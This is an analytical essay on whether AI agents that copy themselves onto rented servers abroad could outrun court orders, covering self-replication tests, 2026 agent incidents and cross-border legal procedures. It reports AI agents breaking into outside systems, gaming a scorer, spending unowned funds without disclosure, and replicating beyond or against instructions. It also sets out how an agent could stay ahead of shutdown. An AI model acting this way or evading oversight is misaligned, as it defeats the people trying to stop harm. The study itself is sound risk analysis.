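# Automated server redeployment and the speed of cross-border legal action

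## The problem and the argument in outline

Automated server redeployment means restarting software on a new server, without a person's help, when the old one is lost or expected to be lost. A server is a computer, usually in a data centre, that does work for other computers over the internet, and companies rent servers out by the hour. Businesses redeploy software automatically every day to keep their websites running when faults occur. The same technique creates a legal problem when the software does harm, because a court can normally compel only people and companies within its own country, while the new server may be in any country that has a data centre.

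In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs on a rented server in country A and uses it to break into the e-mail accounts of several hundred people. A court in A orders the company that owns the server to disable it, and the company does so within the hour. But the day before, the agent had opened an account with a company in country B, paid in cryptocurrency and started a copy of itself there, which continues the same work. The court's order does not bind the company in B. Someone must now find the new server, show that it runs the same software and persuade an authority in B to act, and by then the agent may have copied itself to a server in country C.

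The outcome of such a chase depends on two lengths of time. Replacement time runs from the loss of a server to the start of a working substitute. Response time runs from a server's first harmful use until someone disables it, and includes discovering the harm, tracing it to a server, obtaining the authority to act, and acting. In the invented case, the replacement time is zero because the copy was already running when the first server went down.

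### Agents, servers and courts

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act on computers and online services without a person directing each step. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists reading e-mail, browsing the web, writing code and operating other programs among the things agents do. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Whoever holds the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and a copy works as well as the original. Moving an agent therefore means moving the weights, the program that links the model to its tools, and any notes the agent has kept about its task. Disabling the old server does not stop a copy running elsewhere.

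Some agents do not carry their weights with them. Instead, the program on the rented server queries the model over the internet, through the company that runs it. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a harmful version, in which the agent uses credentials stolen from human customers to reach a commercial model. However often such an agent changes servers, the company can cut it off without going to court by closing the accounts it uses.

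To rent a server, a customer opens an account with a provider, a company that rents out servers or computing time. The customer supplies contact details and a means of payment, chooses a machine and a location from a menu, and receives a network address and a login key. Some providers also check the customer's identity, a step known as know-your-customer (KYC). Many providers accept orders from programs, so an agent could in principle do all of this. RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of self-copying, lists four abilities that an agent would need: obtaining such resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there for long periods. The British government's AI Security Institute lists signing up for a cloud account and getting past a simple identity check among the tasks in these tests.

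Several parties can take a rented server offline. The customer can shut it down, and the provider can stop the machine or suspend the account. The data centre operator can cut the power, network companies can cut the traffic, and local police can seize the machine. A court cannot do any of this directly, so it issues a compulsory order, which a provider must by law obey, to a party that can.

Such an order has force only where the court can punish disobedience. International law forbids a state to exercise its powers on another state's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. If a provider has an office or a bank account in country A, a court there may be able to make it disable even machines that it keeps in country B. A provider with neither staff nor property in A risks little by ignoring the order. To reach that provider,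 prosecutors in A have to request mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state asks another to use its legal powers on the first state's behalf, and a private claimant has to go to a court in B.

### The argument and the main objections to it

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the safety group Palisade Research, has put the fear in its broadest form. The world is rapidly approaching the point, he said in remarks that appear in Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. A narrower argument, confined to rented servers and legal orders, runs as follows:

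1. Software can obtain a server abroad in minutes or hours.
2. A compulsory order effective abroad takes weeks or more.
3. Disabling one server achieves little if a substitute starts before the next order.
4. Therefore orders sought case by case cannot contain such software.

The main objection to premise 1 is that the most capable models need scarce and expensive hardware, so an ordinary server is not enough. Premise 2 arguably assumes that all requests move at the pace of routine ones, although courts and police also have urgent procedures. Premise 3 leaves out that each lost server also means the loss of money and an account, and that its records may lead investigators to its replacement. Even if the conclusion is true, it may matter little, because case-by-case orders are only one way to get a server disabled.

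There are at least three other ways. A court can make a standing order that also covers servers, addresses or domains that investigators identify later. Governments and companies can agree on an emergency protocol before any incident, setting out who decides, who acts and by what deadline. Or a provider can suspend a customer under its terms of service without waiting for a court.

The reasoning also has a gap. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that the condition in premise 3 holds, but both can be true of an agent that a single order stops permanently. Obtaining a server is only one part of replacement time. The weights must also reach the new machine, which is impossible if the only copy was on the disabled server, and the agent's money must last. Similarly, the order is only one part of response time. If investigators take two months to notice a server and a court takes two days to deal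 with it, a faster court would change very little, because most of the delay comes from detection rather than the law.

Of the four objections, the one about hardware has drawn the most comment. In the Associated Press story *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun described people shutting a model down in one place while "it's popping up over in Russia", where they cannot follow. He called this "completely unrealistic" because today's best models need massive data centres and few places in the world can host them.

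About three weeks later, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to think that the obstacle will shrink. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they estimated that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. In their own tests, however, the only openly available model that completed the simplified exercise has 744 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and takes up more than a terabyte, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. That is far too large for a television box, but providers rent out machines built for models of this size, at a correspondingly high price. For rented servers, then, the objection is mostly about cost and supply, and it applies most strongly to the largest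 models.

The security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that hundreds of gigabytes moving across a monitored company network would look suspicious, so an agent that breaks into one risks being noticed. But many customers download large models to rented servers, and the size of the file alone would give the provider little reason to look closer.

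### Three situations behind the phrase "rogue AI"

Whether the argument applies depends on who is running the model, which the phrase "rogue AI" hides. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Some people have applied the idea to events in which no known AI agent was involved. When technical failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and the bank JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was to blame. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the causes were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

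The incidents that made the phrase common in 2026 were break-ins by agents whose developers still ran the model. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Someone had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident, searched about 481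 million transcripts and reported no other case as severe, although it relied partly on Claude to read them.

This situation has occurred more than once. It can do serious damage across borders, but stopping it doesn't require a foreign court. The weights are on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can halt the agents once it notices what they are doing.

In an escape, by contrast, the weights have left the developer, an agent runs on them with no person in charge, and only those who control the new hardware can turn it off. The argument is about this situation, which remains hypothetical as of late 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types of activity: breaking in and breaking out, which he says have happened, and full escape and the infiltration of organisations from inside, which he says have not. Anthropic takes the same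 view in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026): "We don’t yet have a full rogue replicator". However, weights often leave developers lawfully, because many companies publish them, and an agent could download a published model instead of stealing a secret one. No agent has yet been observed doing this and then keeping itself running on servers of its own.

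Criminal software run by people, by contrast, is decades old. The WannaCry program, which spread by itself and locked the files on computers it reached, hit Britain's National Health Service among many others. Kimwolf, a network of devices hijacked by hackers, infected more than two million machines at its peak, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that people who use AI to improve their attacks are a bigger threat now than AI systems acting on their own.

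Cases of this kind are relevant because criminals also rent servers abroad and replace the ones they lose, so their history offers evidence about how fast servers can be redeployed and how fast legal action can cross borders. Kimwolf itself is a poor guide here because it used hijacked television boxes. The owner of such a box does not know it has been hijacked, and there is no provider to whom a court could send an order, whereas a rented server comes with a company, an account and a record of payment.

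### An agent that pays for its own computing

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In the story that Gulf News carried, he described how an escape might begin. An AI system that bends the rules to reach its goals could contact a company that sells computing time and arrange to run on its hardware, which the system's developer does not control. After that, he said, "there’s no one to turn you off", either because the system pays for the service or because the people who pay do not know it is there. It could then spread by hacking more machines or finding money, such as Bitcoin.

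Aguirre's description is not quite right for a rented server, because the provider that the agent pays can end the service. The description holds if the provider does not know what the machine is doing, refuses to act, or acts only after a copy has started elsewhere. It fits hijacked hardware better, because nobody bills the agent there.

There is little evidence that an agent would fund itself. The closest observed case is from June 2026, when an OpenAI model in training needed to pay a network fee and had no funded wallet. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model searched for accounts with exposed keys, spent the balance of one without permission and did not disclose this. The currency was a test version with no value, and the model did not rent anything with it. However, the model did treat a lack of funds as an obstacle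 to get around, which is one of the things Aguirre's account requires.

Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University quoted in the same story, is less alarmed by the 2026 incidents. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he said. He said that the security of the test environments was extremely lax and that the agents communicated with one another because training had rewarded them for it. He was discussing the summer's break-ins, not Aguirre's scenario, so the two men do not strictly contradict each other. METR's finding about the scorer supports Misra. Mint's commentary *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* also supports him, stressing that the agents did not attack Hugging Face to escape.

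The break-ins are therefore weak evidence that an agent would seek its own server to keep itself running. But Aguirre's scenario does not depend on that motive. An agent with a long task and a budget might, like a careful engineer, rent a second server so that the work would survive a fault in the first. Once the copy is running in country B, the court in country A has the same difficulty whatever the reason for the copy. Misra's diagnosis matters more at an earlier stage, because if careless test environments and badly chosen rewards produce the behaviour, developers can correct both while the weights are still on their own machines.

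## How quickly software can rent and start a server abroad

The first premise, that software can obtain a server abroad in minutes or hours, holds for only some agents, largely because they differ in what has to be moved. A light agent, one that queries its model over the internet, runs on the cheapest server a provider offers, and moving it means copying a few megabytes of code and notes. An agent that runs its own copy of the model also needs the model's weights, a file that may be thousands of times larger, and a server with processors powerful enough to run the model.

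Light agents move fastest, but every copy stops working once the company that runs the model revokes access. To keep going, a light agent could install a published model as a substitute. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, tested roughly this by having agents driven by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 break into a second machine and set up a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B, a published model. Opus succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task, compared with 19% for Qwen on the same exercise. The substitute would therefore be much less capable than the agent that installed it.

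### From opening an account to resuming work

A customer starting from nothing must complete six stages. The times for the first four are rough estimates based on ordinary commercial practice, not measurements, and providers differ widely.

| Stage | Time if nothing goes wrong | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | A few minutes | Staff review of a suspicious sign-up: hours or days |
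| Passing an identity check | Minutes if automatic; none if the provider does not ask | Staff review of documents: a day or more |
| Paying | Seconds by card; seconds to about an hour in cryptocurrency | A declined card, or a provider that waits for extra confirmations |
| Starting the machine | One to several minutes | No suitable machine free: days or longer |
| Copying the software | Seconds for a light agent; minutes to hours with weights | A slow or crowded connection |
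| Resuming work | Seconds for a light agent; minutes to load weights | A faulty installation: hours, or complete failure |

The server's location hardly affects these times, because start-up works the same way in every country. The provider's software finds a physical machine with spare capacity, puts a standard operating system on it and connects it to the network. Customers usually rent a share of a machine, which is ready in a minute or so. A whole machine with several AI processors can take much longer.

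Moving to a data centre abroad does little to delay legal action if the agent's provider has offices in country A, because a court there may still bind the company. To gain more time, the agent has to move to a provider with no presence in A. This is slower than switching data centres within one provider, because it usually requires a new account and possibly a new identity check.

An agent can replace a lost server much faster if it has prepared beforehand. If it already has a verified and funded account in country B, it only has to start a machine, copy the software and resume work. An identity check therefore delays an agent's first server with a new provider much more than a restart in an existing account. The check delays the agent again whenever a provider closes the account along with the server and the agent has to find another provider.

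### Copying the weights

Simple arithmetic gives the copying time. If S is the size of the files in gigabytes and B is the speed of the slowest link between the two machines in gigabits per second, the time in seconds is

t = 8S/B

because a byte contains eight bits. A model of 13 GB, which has about 6.5 billion parameters at the common two bytes each, takes 8 × 13 / 1 = 104 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. A terabyte (1,000 GB) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at the same speed. At 10 Gbit/s it takes about 13 minutes.

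The size of a model file depends on how precisely it stores each number. GLM-5.2, the 744-billion-parameter model that completed Anthropic's exercise, is about 1.5 TB at two bytes per parameter and would take 3.3 hours to transfer at 1 Gbit/s. At half a byte per parameter, it is 372 GB and would take about 50 minutes, usually with some loss of quality.

These figures are lower limits. A long-distance connection shared with other users seldom runs at its nominal speed for hours, and the formula also assumes that a machine with the file can still send it.

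An agent running a published model does not need such a machine of its own. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already using. In a smaller number, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. An agent that downloads the weights can recover even if it loses its old server entirely, provided it has kept its notes and login keys elsewhere. An agent running on stolen secret weights has no public source and would have to store a spare copy in advance. This storage is cheap because a machine that only keeps a file needs no AI processors.

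After the file arrives, the server must load it into its processors' memory. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the Palisade study, ran on one processor with 80 GB of memory. A terabyte of weights would require 13 such processors, not counting the memory needed to run the model.

The total time for these stages supports the premise for an agent that has prepared. With an account ready, a light agent can be running again within a few minutes. An agent with 13 GB of weights needs perhaps ten minutes, and one with a terabyte needs between half an hour and several hours if the hardware is available. The premise is doubtful for an agent that has to open an account with a provider whose staff examine documents, because one working day of review is longer than all the technical stages combined.

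### Cards, cryptocurrency and stablecoins

Paying in cryptocurrency hardly speeds up an ordinary server rental, although accounts of escaping AI, including Aguirre's, often mention Bitcoin. When a customer pays by card, the bank approves the charge within seconds, and the provider normally starts the service at once, even though the money arrives a day or more later. Bitcoin payments take longer to confirm because the network adds a batch of transactions to its public ledger only about every ten minutes, and a cautious recipient may wait for six batches, or about an hour. Some newer cryptocurrency networks confirm payments in seconds, about as fast as a card.

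Card and Bitcoin payments differ more in whether they can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a charge for months afterward, and the bank may then take the money back from the provider. Only the recipient can return a confirmed Bitcoin payment. A provider that accepts cards can lose money when a thief pays with a stolen number, so it has a commercial reason to check who is paying. Irreversible payments remove most of that reason, leaving the law and the provider's concern for its reputation.

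Cards also identify the payer better than cryptocurrency does, because a bank has normally verified the cardholder. A cryptocurrency address carries no name, and a program can create one without anyone's approval. But the ledger is public and permanent, so investigators can often trace a payment back to an exchange that has a record of who bought the currency.

Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a program "cannot simply appear as a counterparty" in regulated finance, because somebody must open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks and settle who is liable. In decentralised finance, where programs on a public ledger replace banks and brokers, software-controlled addresses can already transact without such an account. Gong adds that this does not make decentralised finance safer or preferable.

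Since 2025, several companies have built payment systems for agents. Many use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar, so that a price does not change between the quote and the payment. Gong discusses x402, a system for which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase publishes documentation. It is named after 402, the web status code for "payment required". When an agent requests data or a service, the seller's server replies with that code and a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, the agent repeats the request with the payment attached, and the server checks the payment and delivers. The exchange requires no invoice, subscription or human involvement.

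Such a system saves a few minutes of form-filling per purchase. It was designed for buying things like data and single queries to a model, and it speeds up server rental only if the provider sells servers through it. The provider can still ask for identification, however the customer pays.

Some features of these systems would hinder an agent without an owner. The framework in Gong assumes that a person or institution remains legally responsible for each agent, and it includes wallets that enforce spending limits and public registries that record an agent's identity and reputation. A seller could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An agent that pays in stablecoins avoids the bank, but issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze the coins at a particular address, which nobody can do with Bitcoin.

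### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have been testing since before 2025 whether a model can get through parts of these stages on its own. RepliBench remains the test that comes closest to measuring whether a model can rent a server. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the four abilities RepliBench covers into smaller ones that could each be tested, which produced 20 families of tasks. AISI's summary, *RepliBench*, puts the number of individual tasks at 65 in one place and 86 in another, so the number of families is the safer figure.

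One family of tasks asked the model to open an account with Amazon's cloud service and confirm it by e-mail and text message. Another asked it to pass a simple identity check by producing a selfie and a matching picture of an invented identity card. The researchers simulated the providers and payment firms wherever possible, and never asked a model to complete the whole sequence. The test could therefore give evidence that a model was unable to copy itself, but even a perfect score would not show that it could.

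The models of early 2025 did well on tasks with a clear interface. AISI found them strong at using providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency transactions. But they failed the identity check completely. Many tried to draw the identity card with basic graphics software, which produced images that were far too crude. AISI expected scores to improve substantially with newer image generators, so this failure is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

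The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, with a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough to score 50%, since 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.5. At that rate an agent would need about 15 tries on average. This hardly matters for measuring ability, but an agent that has to act quickly loses time with every failed attempt, and repeated failures at sign-up may also attract a provider's attention.

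The news site Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* that success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which contains results from the third quarter of 2025, reports this improvement only in "controlled, simplified environments", and one of its charts labels the skill "simplified self-replication". AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

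This seems slightly at odds with the earlier finding that models were good at renting machines. The most likely explanation is that the earlier tests used simulated providers, which do not run out of machines or pass unusual applications to a suspicious employee. The scores show that models can complete the sign-up forms, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a real provider would accept the customer.

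The Palisade study ran the whole sequence, except that the agent broke into servers instead of renting them. The researchers rented the machines, put a deliberately weak website on each target without further defences, and told the agent to break in and install a copy. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to the next across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each successful move took about 50 minutes on average and that crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving within a region.

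That time includes finding and exploiting a security flaw, which a paying customer doesn't need to do, and excludes opening an account, passing an identity check, paying and starting the machine, so it doesn't measure how long renting takes. The weights come to about 54 GB at two bytes per parameter and would take about seven minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s, so the break-in and installation probably took up most of each move. An agent that rents a server could skip the break-in, but opening an account could take up the time saved.

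The figure of 2 hours and 41 minutes also comes from a successful run, and most runs failed. In single moves, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47. Air and colleagues found that this model often broke in successfully but then failed because the sub-agent it had started to do the copying could not find the weights. Its success rate also fell from 19% on the first move to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, where the targets had different flaws. If those rates held for an unbroken chain with one attempt at each move, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. The odds are better for an agent whose old server is still running, because it can try again, but an agent whose server has just gone offline may be unable to.

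In all of these tests, someone had told the model to make copies or carry out a step towards copying. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models without that instruction. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, they gave 21 models ordinary maintenance work on a cluster, a group of computers that software manages as one. In one task, the agent ran an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. Starting more copies of the service was a sensible solution, and the researchers counted how many more the agent started than it needed.

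More than half of the models had a marked tendency to make too many copies. Over ten trials of the task, Qwen-2.5-72B started 66 copies and exceeded the requirement every time. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the task just as reliably with 20 copies and never exceeded the requirement. When the task forbade using the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in all ten.

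This is relevant to the idea that an agent might start a second server just to get its work done. It is weak evidence about speed, because the cluster was already there and one command was enough to start a copy. The agent did not have to open an account, pay anyone or send a file abroad. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, adds a scenario in which an agent faces repeated threats of termination. That is closer to the situation of an agent about to lose its server, although it too tests behaviour under pressure rather than the renting of servers.

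In Anthropic's study of October 2026, Zhou and Freeman's researchers used hardware that nobody would need to rent. They split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. An agent that has to read error messages and write commands at that pace will be slow. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports in *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* that setting up a smaller model to run took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one 71 to 150 hours.

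The separate experiment on spreading used eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, but Tom's Hardware points out that it ran on another server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on the targets instead of copying itself. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports further objections from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. He objected that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the targets required no password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still had not shown what the headline claimed.

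Kurtzer is right about what the experiment demonstrated, but two of its other results are useful for rented servers, where slow processors and locked television boxes are not a concern. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, so an agent might not need the same kind of machine each time it moves. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An agent that moves often may therefore get better at moving, as long as its notes survive.

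### What slows an agent in practice

Identity checks are the obstacle most likely to extend the process from minutes to days, though how long they take depends on who carries them out. A program that compares a photograph with a document answers quickly but may accept a forgery, while an employee who doubts the document and asks for another takes longer and is harder to fool. RepliBench describes the check as a serious barrier to the traditional financial system "without human enablers". A person who opens accounts on an agent's behalf removes the barrier, whether that person is an accomplice or believes the customer to be an ordinary business. However, investigators can find that person and a court can punish them.

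Powerful AI processors are scarcer than ordinary servers. Large cloud providers commonly set a new customer's allowance of them at zero, so the customer must request more and sometimes explain what they are for. A reply can take a day or longer, and even an approved customer may find that none are free in the chosen country. An agent has a better chance if it can use several types of machine in several countries, but each additional provider may require another account and another check.

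How much this matters depends on the size of the model, and the size that an agent needs is falling. Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 at this kind of task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. At two bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB, so it would fit on a single 80 GB processor and take eight minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s, compared with 3.3 hours for GLM-5.2. The projection may be wrong, because it assumes that progress on past tests carries over to this one. It also concerns only the ability to spread under easy conditions, and a small model that can do that may still be far less capable of doing harm than the largest models.

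An agent can work faster on a few rented machines than on a huge number of hijacked television boxes, but it has to pay for the machines for as long as it runs. Anthropic estimated, according to Centrum.cz, that a network of such boxes as large as Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 processors. A moderately sized company could rent that many processors.

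At an assumed price of $3 per processor per hour, one processor costs about $2,200 a month. A terabyte of weights requires 13 processors, which cost about $28,000 a month. Keeping a second server ready cuts the replacement time to nearly zero but doubles the bill. A light agent's server costs only a few dollars a month, although somebody must also pay for the agent's queries to the model. In RepliBench, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Persuading real people month after month is harder, and every payment leaves a record with a bank or on a public ledger.

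Keeping a server also takes work. Providers send bills and warnings, software needs updates, and a customer who does not answer a complaint may lose the account. In AISI's 2025 tests, models were weaker at setting up a lasting installation and keeping access to it than at renting the machine. After each move, the agent has a new installation to maintain, new keys to store and new bills to pay, so an agent that moves every few hours spends much of its time and money on moving.

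## How long it takes to disable a server in another country

The second premise is that a compulsory order effective abroad takes weeks or more. Formal requests between states are usually said to take several months, but almost all of these figures measure how long a prosecutor waits for evidence, not how long it takes to have a server switched off. An authority in the provider's country can sometimes have a server switched off on the day it learns of the problem. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on who acts, and how much it matters depends on how much time passes before anyone goes to court.

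### From the first harm to the shutdown

In the invented case, six things have to happen before the copy in country B stops reading people's e-mail:

1. Discovery: someone notices the break-ins.
2. Attribution: investigators trace them to a particular server.
3. Finding the provider: they work out which company can switch that server off.
4. An order at home: a prosecutor or court in A authorises a request.
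5. Recognition abroad: an authority in B accepts the request and turns it into an order that binds the provider.
6. Execution: the provider disables the machine.

If each stage begins when the previous one ends, the response time is the sum

R = d + a + f + h + r + e

with one letter for each stage, in the same order. Only h and r are legal stages in the ordinary sense. Investigators can shorten the total by overlapping the stages, for example by warning the police in B while they are still tracing the server.

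Discovery can take any length of time, because the victims may never learn that someone has read their mail. Attribution can be very quick if the agent connected directly, because the mail company's logs then show the rented server's network address. If the agent connected through other machines, investigators have to trace each one, perhaps by asking a different company in a different country each time. An address and proof of what the server is doing are enough to justify disabling it, even if investigators don't know who rented it or trained the model.

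Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of internet addresses, and a lookup takes seconds. But the registered holder may have leased the address to a reseller, and a prosecutor who knows the company's name still has to find out which of its offices handles legal requests. The EU's SIRIUS project, which helps investigators obtain data from online companies, surveyed judges and prosecutors about their work in 2024. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) reports that 46% of them listed working out how and where to send a request among their three main problems in approaching foreign companies directly. Disabling the server takes minutes if the provider has staff on duty.

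### One request from prosecutor to provider

Suppose A and B have a treaty on mutual legal assistance, at least one of them is outside the EU, and a prosecutor in A wants the authorities in B to seize the server. The prosecutor writes a request setting out the facts, the offence and the measure sought. The request has to satisfy the treaty and the laws of both countries, and it usually needs a translation. A central authority in A, normally part of the justice ministry, checks it and sends it to its counterpart in B.

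Officials in B then check that the request is complete and that their own law permits the measure. Many states, for instance, require the conduct to also be a crime under their law. The officials then pass the file to a local prosecutor or police force, who may need a judge's approval before anyone can serve an order on the provider.

Very little of the time it takes to disable a server in another country is spent working on the server. The European Commission's 2018 impact assessment, written before the EU changed its law, describes translations and "a significant number of formal approvals" on the requesting side. Authorities often still sent requests and follow-up questions by post or fax. The receiving state has little reason to hurry, because the crime is usually another country's concern, and some states had not hired enough people to keep up with foreign requests. The United States,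 where the largest online companies are based, received about ten times as many requests as it sent.

A request that fails a foreign legal test may have to repeat part of the process. American law requires probable cause for a search, meaning facts that make it likely the search will find evidence of a crime, and European prosecutors will know that test less well than their own country's. Even so, only 14% of the judicial respondents to Europol and Eurojust listed drafting among their main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, compared with 73% who listed the length of the procedure.

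A request to disable a server could take more or less time than a request for evidence. Evidence has to be sent back to A, often through the same offices that handled the request, and a shutdown skips that step. But a judge in B may want stronger proof before ordering a shutdown, because a mistaken one can ruin the customer's business, while copying the customer's data leaves the business running.

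The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, the main treaty in this area, allows one state to ask another to disable a server. Article 31, quoted in the Council of Europe's *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), lets one party ask another to search, seize or "similarly secure" data on a computer in its territory. The corresponding domestic powers, set out in Article 19, include making data inaccessible. The receiving state must respond faster if the data are particularly vulnerable to loss or modification, which is plainly true of an agent that can move or delete itself. But the police may prefer to copy the server quietly and leave it running in the hope that it will lead them to others, so the harm may continue for a while even if the request helps the investigation.

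The request also has to name an offence, and software cannot commit one. In practice, prosecutors open such cases against persons unknown, and they would seldom know at the outset that nobody was directing the agent. Any difficulty would come later, if the investigation showed that there was no offender and B's authorities began to doubt that the case was still a criminal matter.

### What the published figures measure

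According to the European Commission, a mutual legal assistance procedure takes 10 months on average. A European Investigation Order, which most EU states use among themselves, must be completed within 120 days, with 30 days to decide whether to carry out the order and 90 days to do so. Denmark and Ireland do not take part in the scheme, so requests to them still go through mutual legal assistance. Many online companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

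The 10-month average is an old figure, and it may describe requests to one very busy country, the United States, better than requests in general. EUbusiness cites it in explaining why the EU wanted an agreement with the United States, and a review group appointed by President Obama gave about the same average in 2013 for requests sent there. The average also doesn't show how much urgent and routine cases differ, and if it covers only requests that were eventually answered, it leaves out the worst cases. In a survey of 76 officials for the European Commission's assessment, the typical estimate was that judicial requests to non-EU countries succeeded 45% of the time for basic subscriber details and 30% of the time for message content.

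The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, collected replies from 42 countries in 2013 and 2014 and concluded that response times of six to 24 months were normal. Authorities often did not use the procedure because they considered it too complex and slow, and many investigations were abandoned. In non-criminal cases, courts have relied on letters rogatory, which are formal requests to a court in another country, usually sent through diplomats. A 2008 version of the US State Department's *Preparation of Letters Rogatory* warned that these could take a year or more.

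The 73% in the SIRIUS survey, published in July 2026 and the most recent of these numbers, is the share of officials who named delay as one of their three main problems. It does not measure how long the delay lasts, so a procedure of six months could produce the same percentage as one of two years. Europol and Eurojust report a more useful figure from the same survey, the 38% who named the lack of a timely reply in urgent cases, such as when someone may be about to destroy evidence. Urgent procedures exist, as noted in the objection to premise 2, but a request sent abroad often does not benefit from them.

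Requests within the EU cause fewer complaints, but still many. For these requests, 38% of respondents complained about the length of the procedure, 25% said that authorities did not always meet the deadlines for investigation orders, and 25% complained about late replies in urgent cases. Authorities therefore sometimes miss the 120-day limit.

| Procedure | Time | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
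| Mutual legal assistance | 10 months | An average given by the European Commission |
| Mutual legal assistance, 2014 | 6 to 24 months | The normal range found by the Council of Europe |
| Letters rogatory, 2008 | A year or more | A warning from the US State Department |
| European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days | A legal limit, sometimes missed |

*Anchoring the need to revise cross-border access to e-evidence* argues that the Commission's 2018 assessment oversimplified the problem and relied on "implicit and unfounded assumptions", which led it to favour direct requests to companies over cooperation between judicial authorities. This is a reason to be cautious about the Commission's estimates of how many investigations fail. It casts less doubt on the finding that the procedure is slow, because the Council of Europe reached the same conclusion from different material, and prosecutors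 who use the procedure were still reporting delays years later.

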